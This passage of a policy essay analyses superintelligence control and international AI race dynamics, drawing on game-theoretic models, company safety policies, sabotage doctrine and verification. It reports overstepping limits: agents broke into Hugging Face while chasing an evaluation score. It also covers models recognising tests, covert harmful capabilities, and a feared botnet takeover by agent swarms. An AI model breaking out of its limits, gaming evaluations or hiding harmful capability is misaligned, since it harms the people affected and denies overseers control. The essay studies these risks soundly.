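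Anthropic deserves some credit for changing its assessment in response to bad news. According to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company's tests now also cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents, and outside evaluators including METR tested the model before release. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 has the best score so far on its automated behavioural audit, and is much less likely than recent models to act outside its boundaries or do things that are hard to reverse.

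The system card also reports that, without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested as agents. A model can therefore get better at staying within its operator's limits and still be worse at refusing a malicious operator.

It is hard to know what "low" means. American regulators, as Engels and colleagues note, expect the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year, and a rating of "low" can't be compared with that standard. The rating also comes from a company that wants to sell the model and uses its own models to help with the research behind the rating.

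A year without a disaster is also weak evidence that the risk is low. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, warns that people may take quiet years as proof that the risk is falling while it is rising. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 5%, a year without one has a probability of 95%, compared with 99.9% if the chance is 0.1%. A quiet year is therefore only about 1.05 times as likely at the lower risk, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate.

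### From present systems to superintelligence

Even if Anthropic is right that the present risk is low, part of its argument will no longer hold as models improve. The first claim in its risk report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. A superintelligence would almost certainly have them. The limitations listed in the report include that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Good audit results become weaker evidence of safety as models get better at recognising audits.

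The bad news may not carry over to superintelligence either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently trying to score well on one evaluation, and nothing suggests that they had plans beyond it. More capable models could better understand the limits set for them and have better reasons to respect them. Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5 and, by Anthropic's account, stays within its boundaries more reliably. In three of the four games that Engels and colleagues tested, greater capability helped the supervisor more than its opponent. Supervisors will also have better AI tools by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, though the tools will help only if they are trustworthy.

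Still, the failures probably deserve more weight than the successes. Supervising a superintelligence should be harder than supervising today's agents, so a company that succeeds with today's agents may still fail with a superintelligence, but one that fails even with today's agents has little reason to expect success later until it has found and fixed the cause. The incidents should therefore lower estimates of the chance of control, *c*, by more than good audit scores raise them, at least for a superintelligence built soon with present methods. They can't bring *c* close to zero, because the companies could have tried harder.

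Researchers could improve on this guesswork by repeating the four games with newer models to see whether the measured trends hold. Engels and colleagues fitted their trend lines to models from early 2025 and before, and much stronger ones now exist. If the lines fail to predict the new results after less than two years of progress, nobody should use them to estimate the chance of controlling a superintelligence. If they hold, the low success rates at large capability gaps become harder to dismiss.

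## How competition changes the chance of keeping control

The chance of controlling a superintelligence also depends on how much time its builder spends on safety, and a builder with a rival close behind may not spend much. In a race, a country may be able to raise *w*, its chance of building first, only by lowering *c*, the chance of control. Suppose it drops some safety tests, which raises *w* from 60% to 70% but cuts *c* from 50% to 40%. Its chance of building first and keeping control then falls from 30% to 28%.

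Whether a country makes that trade depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can show which beliefs would make it sensible to race or to hold back, but it can't predict what Washington or Beijing will decide.

### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI. The chance of disaster then depends only on that team's safety level, and equals 1 − *s*.

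A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own.

The equilibrium is easiest to follow when every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the leading team is ahead by *Δ* and works at safety level *s*. The second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the second team stays behind only if *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead can stay ahead only with a safety level of 0.3 or less, which means at least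 a 70% risk of disaster, while a leader that is 1 ahead can take every precaution.

This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead leaves time for safety work. But the lead has to be large, and the leader has to use that time for safety.

The next table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with *μ* = 2. At that value, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

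| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk, and extra teams usually increase it. More surprisingly, knowledge can also increase the risk, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' strength all choose the same level of safety. Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were almost this ignorant, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

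There are exceptions. Extra teams make a disaster less likely if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. A weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. At *μ* = 10 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. It is also safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own when capability matters little and enmity is below its maximum.

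The finding about knowledge is awkward for arms control, which depends on each side knowing what the other is doing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust. They also leave out enmity above 1, so their model doesn't cover an official who would rather risk a disaster than let a rival win. It also doesn't cover the opposite view, that a disaster would be much worse than any rival's victory.

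### When a pause would serve a country's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow for that opposite view. They conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a country's own interest if the country sees losing control as bad enough. Two of the seven authors, including Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but its mathematics is short enough to check. One intermediate step is printed with the wrong sign, but the final results are correct.

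Two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once whether to race or pause. Five quantities determine what is best for them:

- The capability gap, *Δ*, is how far the frontrunner is ahead, with 0 meaning parity.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, falls on both countries, so a catastrophe is worth −*C* to each. (*C* is a cost, unlike *c*, the chance of control.)
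- Uncertainty, *σ*, is how easily luck can overturn a lead.
- Safety, *s*, is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*Δ*/*σ*))

A country that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(*B*), where *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. With *σ* = 0.1, *B* is 1.5, so racing multiplies the odds by about 4.5. If the two countries are otherwise equal, the racing country's chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%.

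Now let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A country does best to join a rival's pause if

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *q* − 1

and to pause even while its rival races if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *q* − 1

For the frontrunner *q* is 1 − *P*, and for the laggard it is *P*, so two formulas give all four thresholds.

| Situation | Joins a rival's pause if *C* is at least | Pauses alone if *C* is at least |
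|---|---|---|
| Parity, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Frontrunner, *Δ* = 0.2, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Laggard, *Δ* = 0.2, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 3.56 | 16.4 |
| Parity, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Parity, *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The first row is for two equal countries in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty. If *C* is below 1.6, both race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If *C* is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. Between those values, in what they call Trust, each country wants to do what the other does, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.

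They call the remaining outcome Subversion, and it can occur only when there is a gap between the countries. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and *C* is 3. The frontrunner pauses because *C* is above its threshold of 1.35. If the laggard also paused, it would have a 12% chance of a safe win, for an expected value of 0.12. If it races, its chance of winning rises to 38%, but a win then carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and is worth only 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40. The expected value of racing is about 0.15, which is more than 0.12, so the laggard races. The overall chance of catastrophe is about 6%, all of it from the laggard.

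At *C* = 4 the laggard would join the pause instead. The frontrunner would pause anyway, so neither country would need to trust the other. Two equal countries with the same *C* could still race out of mistrust. A lead can therefore make a pause easier to reach, but only if the laggard is also frightened enough to join. Otherwise, it can take advantage of the frontrunner's pause.

Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 sharply lowers both parity thresholds because racing then multiplies a country's odds by only 2.1, for the same 15% risk of catastrophe. A smaller prize also helps, as the row with *W* = 0.7 shows, though it helps less for a country considering pausing alone.

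### What the thresholds leave out

Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In their formulas, however, the two countries' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always builds it. Their "pause" is very careful development that ends in a system people certainly control. If careful development still left a 5% risk, the result would not change much. By the same method, two equal countries would join each other's pause only at a *C* of about 2.0 instead of 1.6.

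The 15% risk is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues chose it after looking at surveys in which the median estimate for extinction is nearer 5%. They went higher because they considered other catastrophes more likely than extinction. In the model, this figure sets both the danger of racing and the speed a racer gains. With a 5% risk, the parity threshold for joining a pause rises from 1.6 to 2.9, because racing is less dangerous. The threshold for pausing alone falls from 8.9 to 5.2, because a racer that gives up less safety also gains less speed. The model can't represent a shortcut that is very fast and only slightly dangerous, or the reverse, though a real developer might find one.

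Countries can also pause now and race later. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to make sense until further safety work would bring less benefit than getting ahead of the rival. The loser of a race might still build its own superintelligence, in which case the risk would not depend only on the winner's precautions. More than two competitors would probably make a stable pause less likely. National leaders also have their own incentives. An American president has an election to think about within four years, which may favour choices that are bad for the country in the longer term.

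Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that both countries assign the same value to *C*. Officials act on how bad they believe a loss of control would be. If American officials put *C* at 10 and Chinese officials put it at 1, and the countries were otherwise equal, the United States would pause alone and China would race. A warning that convinces only one government could therefore weaken that government's position while making the world only somewhat safer.

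Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost has been rising. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, along with opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These are signs of growing worry, but they don't show whether any official's *C* has passed 1.6, since a government gives up almost nothing by signing a declaration.

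Governments' actions are more revealing. Someone who thinks that losing control means extinction, but that a country can recover from a rival's victory, should set *C* well above 9. Under the model, that person should pause alone at a 15% risk, even at parity. Neither Washington nor Beijing has paused. Their officials may value the outcomes differently, think the risk is far below 15%, or not expect superintelligence at all.

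### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

Advocates of racing often argue that a country would like to stop but can't, because its rival would carry on. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that this argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither talked than if both did.

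In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x*, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both suffer harm *K* when AGI arrives, which covers misuse, war and loss of control.

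By accelerating while its rival doesn't, a country raises its chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. So the race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *K*

If *K* is larger than the left-hand side, the race is a coordination game, in which each country wants to match the other.

In this example with made-up numbers, *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, so the left-hand side is 1.6. The entries are what one country can expect.

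| Its own choice | Rival at baseline, *K* = 1 | Rival accelerates, *K* = 1 | Rival at baseline, *K* = 3 | Rival accelerates, *K* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 | 3.4 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Accelerate | 6.6 | 5 | 4.6 | 3 |

With *K* = 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and end up with 5 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. With *K* = 3, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too.

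In both cases, accelerating is the best reply to a rival that accelerates. This would still be true if *K* were a million, because everyone bears the full harm as soon as one country accelerates, even if the slower and more careful country finishes first. Roussel and colleagues make the risk depend on how careful the winner was, so in their model a country that is frightened enough pauses even if its rival doesn't. Their assumption seems more realistic for loss of control, which depends mostly on the system somebody actually builds. RAND's assumption fits the danger of war better, since one country accelerating may be enough to provoke an attack.

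Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and countries earn returns from AI in the meantime. When *K* = 1, a country that accelerates alone gains 0.6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint survives if countries earn at least about 0.07 more per round at the baseline pace than by accelerating. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 0.6. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI seems closer. Countries could also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but the threat works only if they can detect cheating. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

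*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma. It starts from two beliefs that advocates of racing already hold, that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both beliefs are true, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it is finished. The owner would also be more likely to lose control of the system, because an advantage that large requires progress so fast that there would be little time to develop methods of control. Losing control would be as bad as possible, because the system could defeat any army, including its owner's. The few people who controlled the system could also overpower their own country's institutions.

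They conclude that both sides would prefer not to race, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. To match their argument, a country that races alone should get 2 and its rival 0, but their printed table swaps these two numbers. With the corrected numbers, a country does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is more than one in nine.

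The one-in-nine threshold is very low, and it comes from payoffs that Katzke and Futerman made up. Roussel and colleagues' model gives a better idea of how much trust a country might need. For two equal countries with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the required confidence that the rival will pause is about 79% at *C* = 2, 48% at *C* = 3 and 3% at *C* = 8. This supports Katzke and Futerman's point that imperfect trust is enough when the danger is great, but only for governments that already believe in the danger.

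The disagreement with RAND is smaller than it looks from the titles, because RAND's coordination game is the same kind of problem as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Whether a bigger prize encourages racing depends on how *K* changes as the prize grows. In the numerical example, each extra point of advantage for the winner adds 0.2 to the temptation to accelerate. If each extra point also adds more than 0.2 to *K*, a bigger prize makes racing less attractive. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think this would happen, at least when the prize is dominance over every other army. Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the cost as independent, and list this among the limits of their model.

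Katzke and Futerman's argument is less persuasive to someone who expects AI to bring a large but not decisive advantage. A rival would have less reason to start a war over such an advantage, and the system might be easier to control. The benefits of accelerating could then outweigh the risks, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Their own paper also includes a case in which racing makes sense. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it stops, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead. If it thought the chance of China building one were only 5%, it would stop. The decision depends on how much it trusts China, which is probably making the same calculation.

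### Losing, going to war or losing control

Rendall and colleagues combine these dangers into a case against racing. A country that races may lose to its rival or start a war, and somebody may build a system that nobody controls. People in Washington who call for a race usually assume that the United States would win, which makes the danger of losing easy to overlook. At most one country can finish first, and American efforts to speed up could persuade China to try much harder.

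War could come about in several ways. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and some may let machines make decisions about nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and suggest that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are falling behind. If one side has secretly broken into the other's networks, both could enter a confrontation confident of winning. A government that expects to become permanently weaker soon has a reason to fight now, even if its fear is mistaken.

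Katzke and Futerman think a country could avoid provoking an attack only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race themselves. If rivals don't understand, they aren't racing, so there is no need to race them. Secrecy is unlikely to last, because data centres use so much electricity and intelligence agencies can watch where researchers go. If rivals expect to win, the race is too close to leave time for safety work.

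Rendall and colleagues are more cautious about predicting war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, in which case they won't fight over it. China and the United States also seem unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed country over what looks like harmless research. But governments have taken such risks before. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of Katzke and Futerman's argument, cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is a likely place for tension over AI to turn into fighting.

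Officials who regard superintelligence as fantasy are less likely to go to war over it, but they also won't insist on precautions, which makes loss of control more likely. A race adds to that risk by taking time and money away from safety research. It also encourages secrecy, which limits public debate and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together.

The danger grows with the number of developers, as it usually does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Rendall and colleagues cite a count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries in 2020, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Even if every developer is responsible, the least cautious one may decide the outcome. For example, if ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%.

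All these models assume that both sides want to win, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China does. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it believed it was in such a race. If they are right, the United States may be in a trust problem with a rival that is already holding back, and an American sprint could provoke China into racing. But governments can hide such projects for a while, so public restraint is weak evidence of what a country is doing in secret.

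Rendall and colleagues think cooperation on safety research could succeed even if limits on AI development fail. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that would prevent this. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

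Sharing research also makes racing more tempting because it makes racing safer, a drawback their paper doesn't discuss. If shared research cut the risk in Roussel and colleagues' model from 15% to 5% without reducing the speed a racer gains, the *C* at which two equal countries would join each other's pause would rise from 1.6 to about 6.8. Countries that were going to race anyway would be much safer, but two that were close to agreeing on a pause might decide to race instead.

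## What a leading state could do with its lead

A country that is ahead could slow down and use the time for safety work, threaten to wreck rival projects, or offer its rivals an agreement that limits everyone. A government could combine these options, but they sometimes conflict. For example, protecting a data centre against spies also makes it harder for foreign inspectors to check.

### Spending a lead on safety

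Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a large enough lead to use part of it for safety once progress becomes dangerously fast. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, argues for a similar course in a 2026 book. The United States would get ahead, slow down or stop near the dangerous stage, work out how to control the next systems, and start again before anyone overtook it.

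How long a leading state can halt without losing its lead depends on how fast its rival is moving. If the rival advances at a fraction *r* of the leader's former pace, a state with a lead of *L* months can halt for *L*/*r* months before the rival catches up.

| Lead | Rival at half the leader's former pace | Rival at the same pace | Rival at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
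| 6 months | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |

According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei says American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, while the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. So the United States may be able to slow down for up to a year without losing its lead, but the leading American company has much less time unless its American rivals slow down too.

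A halt could itself change *r*. A follower that distils or steals the leader's models has nothing new to copy once the leader stops, so it may slow down. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that China would push the frontier very far by itself. But a rival could speed up once AI automates much of its research, as in the last column.

Export controls are the main way to keep *r* low. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee on behalf of Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it benefits from these controls, but the point is hard to dispute because it is much easier to stop a shipment of chips than to stop researchers from having ideas.

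The leader could slow down instead of stopping completely. If it halves its pace while a rival continues at full speed, a six-month lead lasts a year. The leader makes six months' worth of progress in that year, so it gains six months for safety work, the same as from a full halt, and it also gets newer models to study.

A leading state could use its lead to slow down and do safety research on its most capable models, which is an advantage if useful safety research depends on having such models. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it does. He says slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels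 of capability, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

Nobody knows whether a year or two of research would be enough. If the research fails, the leader faces the same decision as before, but with a rival that has caught up. It would help to decide in advance what result would justify resuming development, because a government that has watched its lead shrink for a year will be tempted to accept weak evidence of safety.

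### Whether leaders would stop

A lead is useful for safety only if its holder is willing to give some of it up. Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

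The new policy resembles Aschenbrenner's and Buchanan's plan in that only a developer with a lead would slow down. The difficulty is that if the leading companies are a few months apart and each waits for a significant lead before pausing, none of them will pause.

By September, Amodei had moved some way back. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

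1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

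He said that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. He also said that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

The companies have since given up some time. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and will extend the training delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January.

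If Anthropic is three months ahead of the next American company, it gives up about half its lead by delaying six weeks. Giving up that much counts against the view that competition makes any restraint impossible. But six weeks is a small part of the year or two Amodei hopes for, and Anthropic's smaller research projects continue during the delay.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the companies decide at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei seems to accept much of this, since he wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

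In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people couldn't build it safely. thezvi can find no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or why he expects the company to notice if it can't. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company, which would show whether his real objection is to China getting ahead or to stopping at all.

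All this evidence concerns companies, while Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a government. A president could order every American developer to slow down together, which would remove their fear of losing to one another. But the president would also hear from generals that the lead was shrinking, and could not easily tell whether a Chinese project had stopped, slowed down or continued in secret.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

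In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a different way to stop a rival from catching up or breaking away. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Each state knows this, so it doesn't try. The three think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

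For the threat to work, a state must first detect the project. Large data centres are hard to hide, and spies can recruit staff or break into company networks. The state must then convince its rival that it would act if the project crossed some line. If the rival goes ahead anyway, the state can escalate. It might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally fire missiles at the building.

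Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that a crisis doesn't worsen by accident. They also want more transparency, so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), reply that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the retaliation would destroy the attacker's country. An AI project can make progress that outsiders don't see, states may disagree about which step is intolerable, and sabotage usually only delays the project.

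Some invented numbers illustrate how much this weakens the threat. If a state has a 60% chance of detecting a project in time and then a 50% chance of damaging it, and successful sabotage delays the project by six months, the expected delay is 0.6 × 0.5 × 6 = 1.8 months. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would readily accept that delay. Repeated attacks would delay the project further, but the victim would also learn from each one how to defend itself.

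Covert sabotage is also hard to use as a threat. If a state reveals how it would corrupt a rival's training run, the rival may be able to fix the weakness, but if the state reveals nothing, the rival may not believe it. The rival is more likely to believe that the state has the missiles for an attack, but less likely to believe that it would fire them at a nuclear power over a computer program.

Hendrycks and his co-authors are most worried about AI systems that do AI research without people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, objects to drawing the line there. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI's David Abecassis argues that such research could move too fast for a rival to notice and respond, so states would need an earlier line that they could observe.

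Events since then support him. AI has begun to speed up its own development, as Amodei said, but no single day marks the change from AI assisting a company's engineers to AI running the development with help from a few of them. A threat to act when that line is crossed therefore has no definite date on which it would be carried out.

An earlier line, such as a limit on the size of data centres, is easy to observe, but a government that enforces it by bombing every large data centre will mostly destroy ordinary services, such as film recommendations and customer support.

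According to RAND's work on preventive attack, the most extreme option, a state will strike first only if it expects a large and lasting shift in power, believes an attack would delay that shift long enough to matter, and is willing to accept the consequences. An attack on data centres might not cause enough delay, because it would leave the victim with its researchers, its algorithms and probably copies of its models.

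Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor is a warning about the second condition. The bombing destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then expanded its nuclear weapons work in secret. An attack on a visible AI project might likewise move the work to places that are harder to watch, which would make later deterrence less reliable.

MAIM also applies to the leading state. The United States has some of the largest data centres in the world, so China has many targets it could threaten to sabotage. Better security would protect them and help the United States use its lead, because a rival could no longer close the gap by theft. But if the United States made its projects safe from sabotage, China would lose its ability to deter them and might act before the protection was complete. Hendrycks and his co-authors are probably right that states will consider sabotage. It seems more useful as a way to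 gain a few months or bring a rival into negotiations than as the basis for a stable arrangement lasting decades.

### What inspectors could check

An agreement would let both sides slow down without relying on threats, if each could check that the other was complying. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) assumes that governments would be skilled, dishonest and determined to cheat, and concludes that states could probably still verify many kinds of agreement, but only after substantial technical and political preparation.

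A leading state could use the chip supply chain as leverage, because only a few companies can manufacture the most advanced chips and frontier developers need very large numbers of them. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes this leverage as significant, but also describes international restraint as one of the hard questions.

| What an agreement limits | How inspectors could check it | What they might miss |
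|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Factory and sales records, serial numbers, counts on site | Smuggled chips, or chips sold before the agreement |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, heat, visits | Small sites spread over a country |
| Training runs | Security features in chips, devices on network cables, logs that inspectors partly re-run | Training disguised as ordinary use |
| Research on algorithms | Interviews, protection for whistleblowers | Most small experiments |

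A large training site is harder to hide than a small one. Suppose each chip and its share of the cooling use 1.4 kilowatts. A site with 100,000 chips then draws 140 megawatts, which a foreign intelligence service should notice. A site with 1,000 chips draws 1.4 megawatts and could sit in an ordinary industrial building. But a training run that takes the large site 90 days would take the small one 9,000 days, or almost 25 years.

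Better algorithms would erode this protection. If they cut the computing needed for the same result to a third each year, then after four years the small site could finish the run in about 111 days. The parties to an agreement would have to lower its limits over time, restrict research on algorithms, or accept that the agreement is temporary. Restricting research is the hardest of these to verify, because inspectors can't detect ideas by looking for large buildings or heavy electricity use.

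Inspectors also have to tell training from other work. Chips training a large model together usually exchange huge amounts of data, more than they do when answering users' questions. A device on the network cables could detect the difference without reading the data. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because the model spends much of the process generating answers.

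No single verification method has to catch every violation of an AI agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches, which combine features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and information from people such as whistleblowers. If each had only a 30% chance of catching a violation, and they were fully independent, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88%. The true figure would be lower, because a government that hid an entire site could defeat several approaches at once.

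A state would also worry about what inspectors might learn. The devices would have to show that a data centre was following the rules without revealing the weights or the algorithms. American companies are already reluctant to give evaluators access at home. thezvi says that developers who promised evaluators employee-like access haven't delivered all of it, partly to protect their intellectual property. American companies would presumably be much less willing to give access to inspectors sent by Beijing.

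This preparation can start before there is a treaty. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities. It reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

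The United States could also practise for an international agreement by regulating its own companies. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to set minimum amounts of computing power that companies must allocate to particular purposes, and to adjust these as measured capabilities rise. Another is to cap the capability of the models that companies may use to automate AI research. Both options require officials who can measure what companies have inside their laboratories, and so would an international agreement.

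### The objection that a halt helps China

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, objects that a one-sided halt would help China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed a slowdown for much the same reason. If the United States had a six-month lead and stopped for a year while China continued at the same pace, the United States would restart six months behind.

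Even people who mainly fear loss of control have reason to worry about a rival that carries on after the leading state halts. The rival may build an uncontrollable system itself, in which case the halt would have changed only when and where it was built. A one-sided halt makes the world safer only if it leads to better methods of control that the eventual builder uses, or persuades the rival to slow down too.

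Amodei accepts much of the objection and tries to address it in his proposal. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore combines pacing with limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. His company, Anthropic, takes an even firmer line on its website, saying that democracies must lead in AI and already have a substantial lead in computing power.

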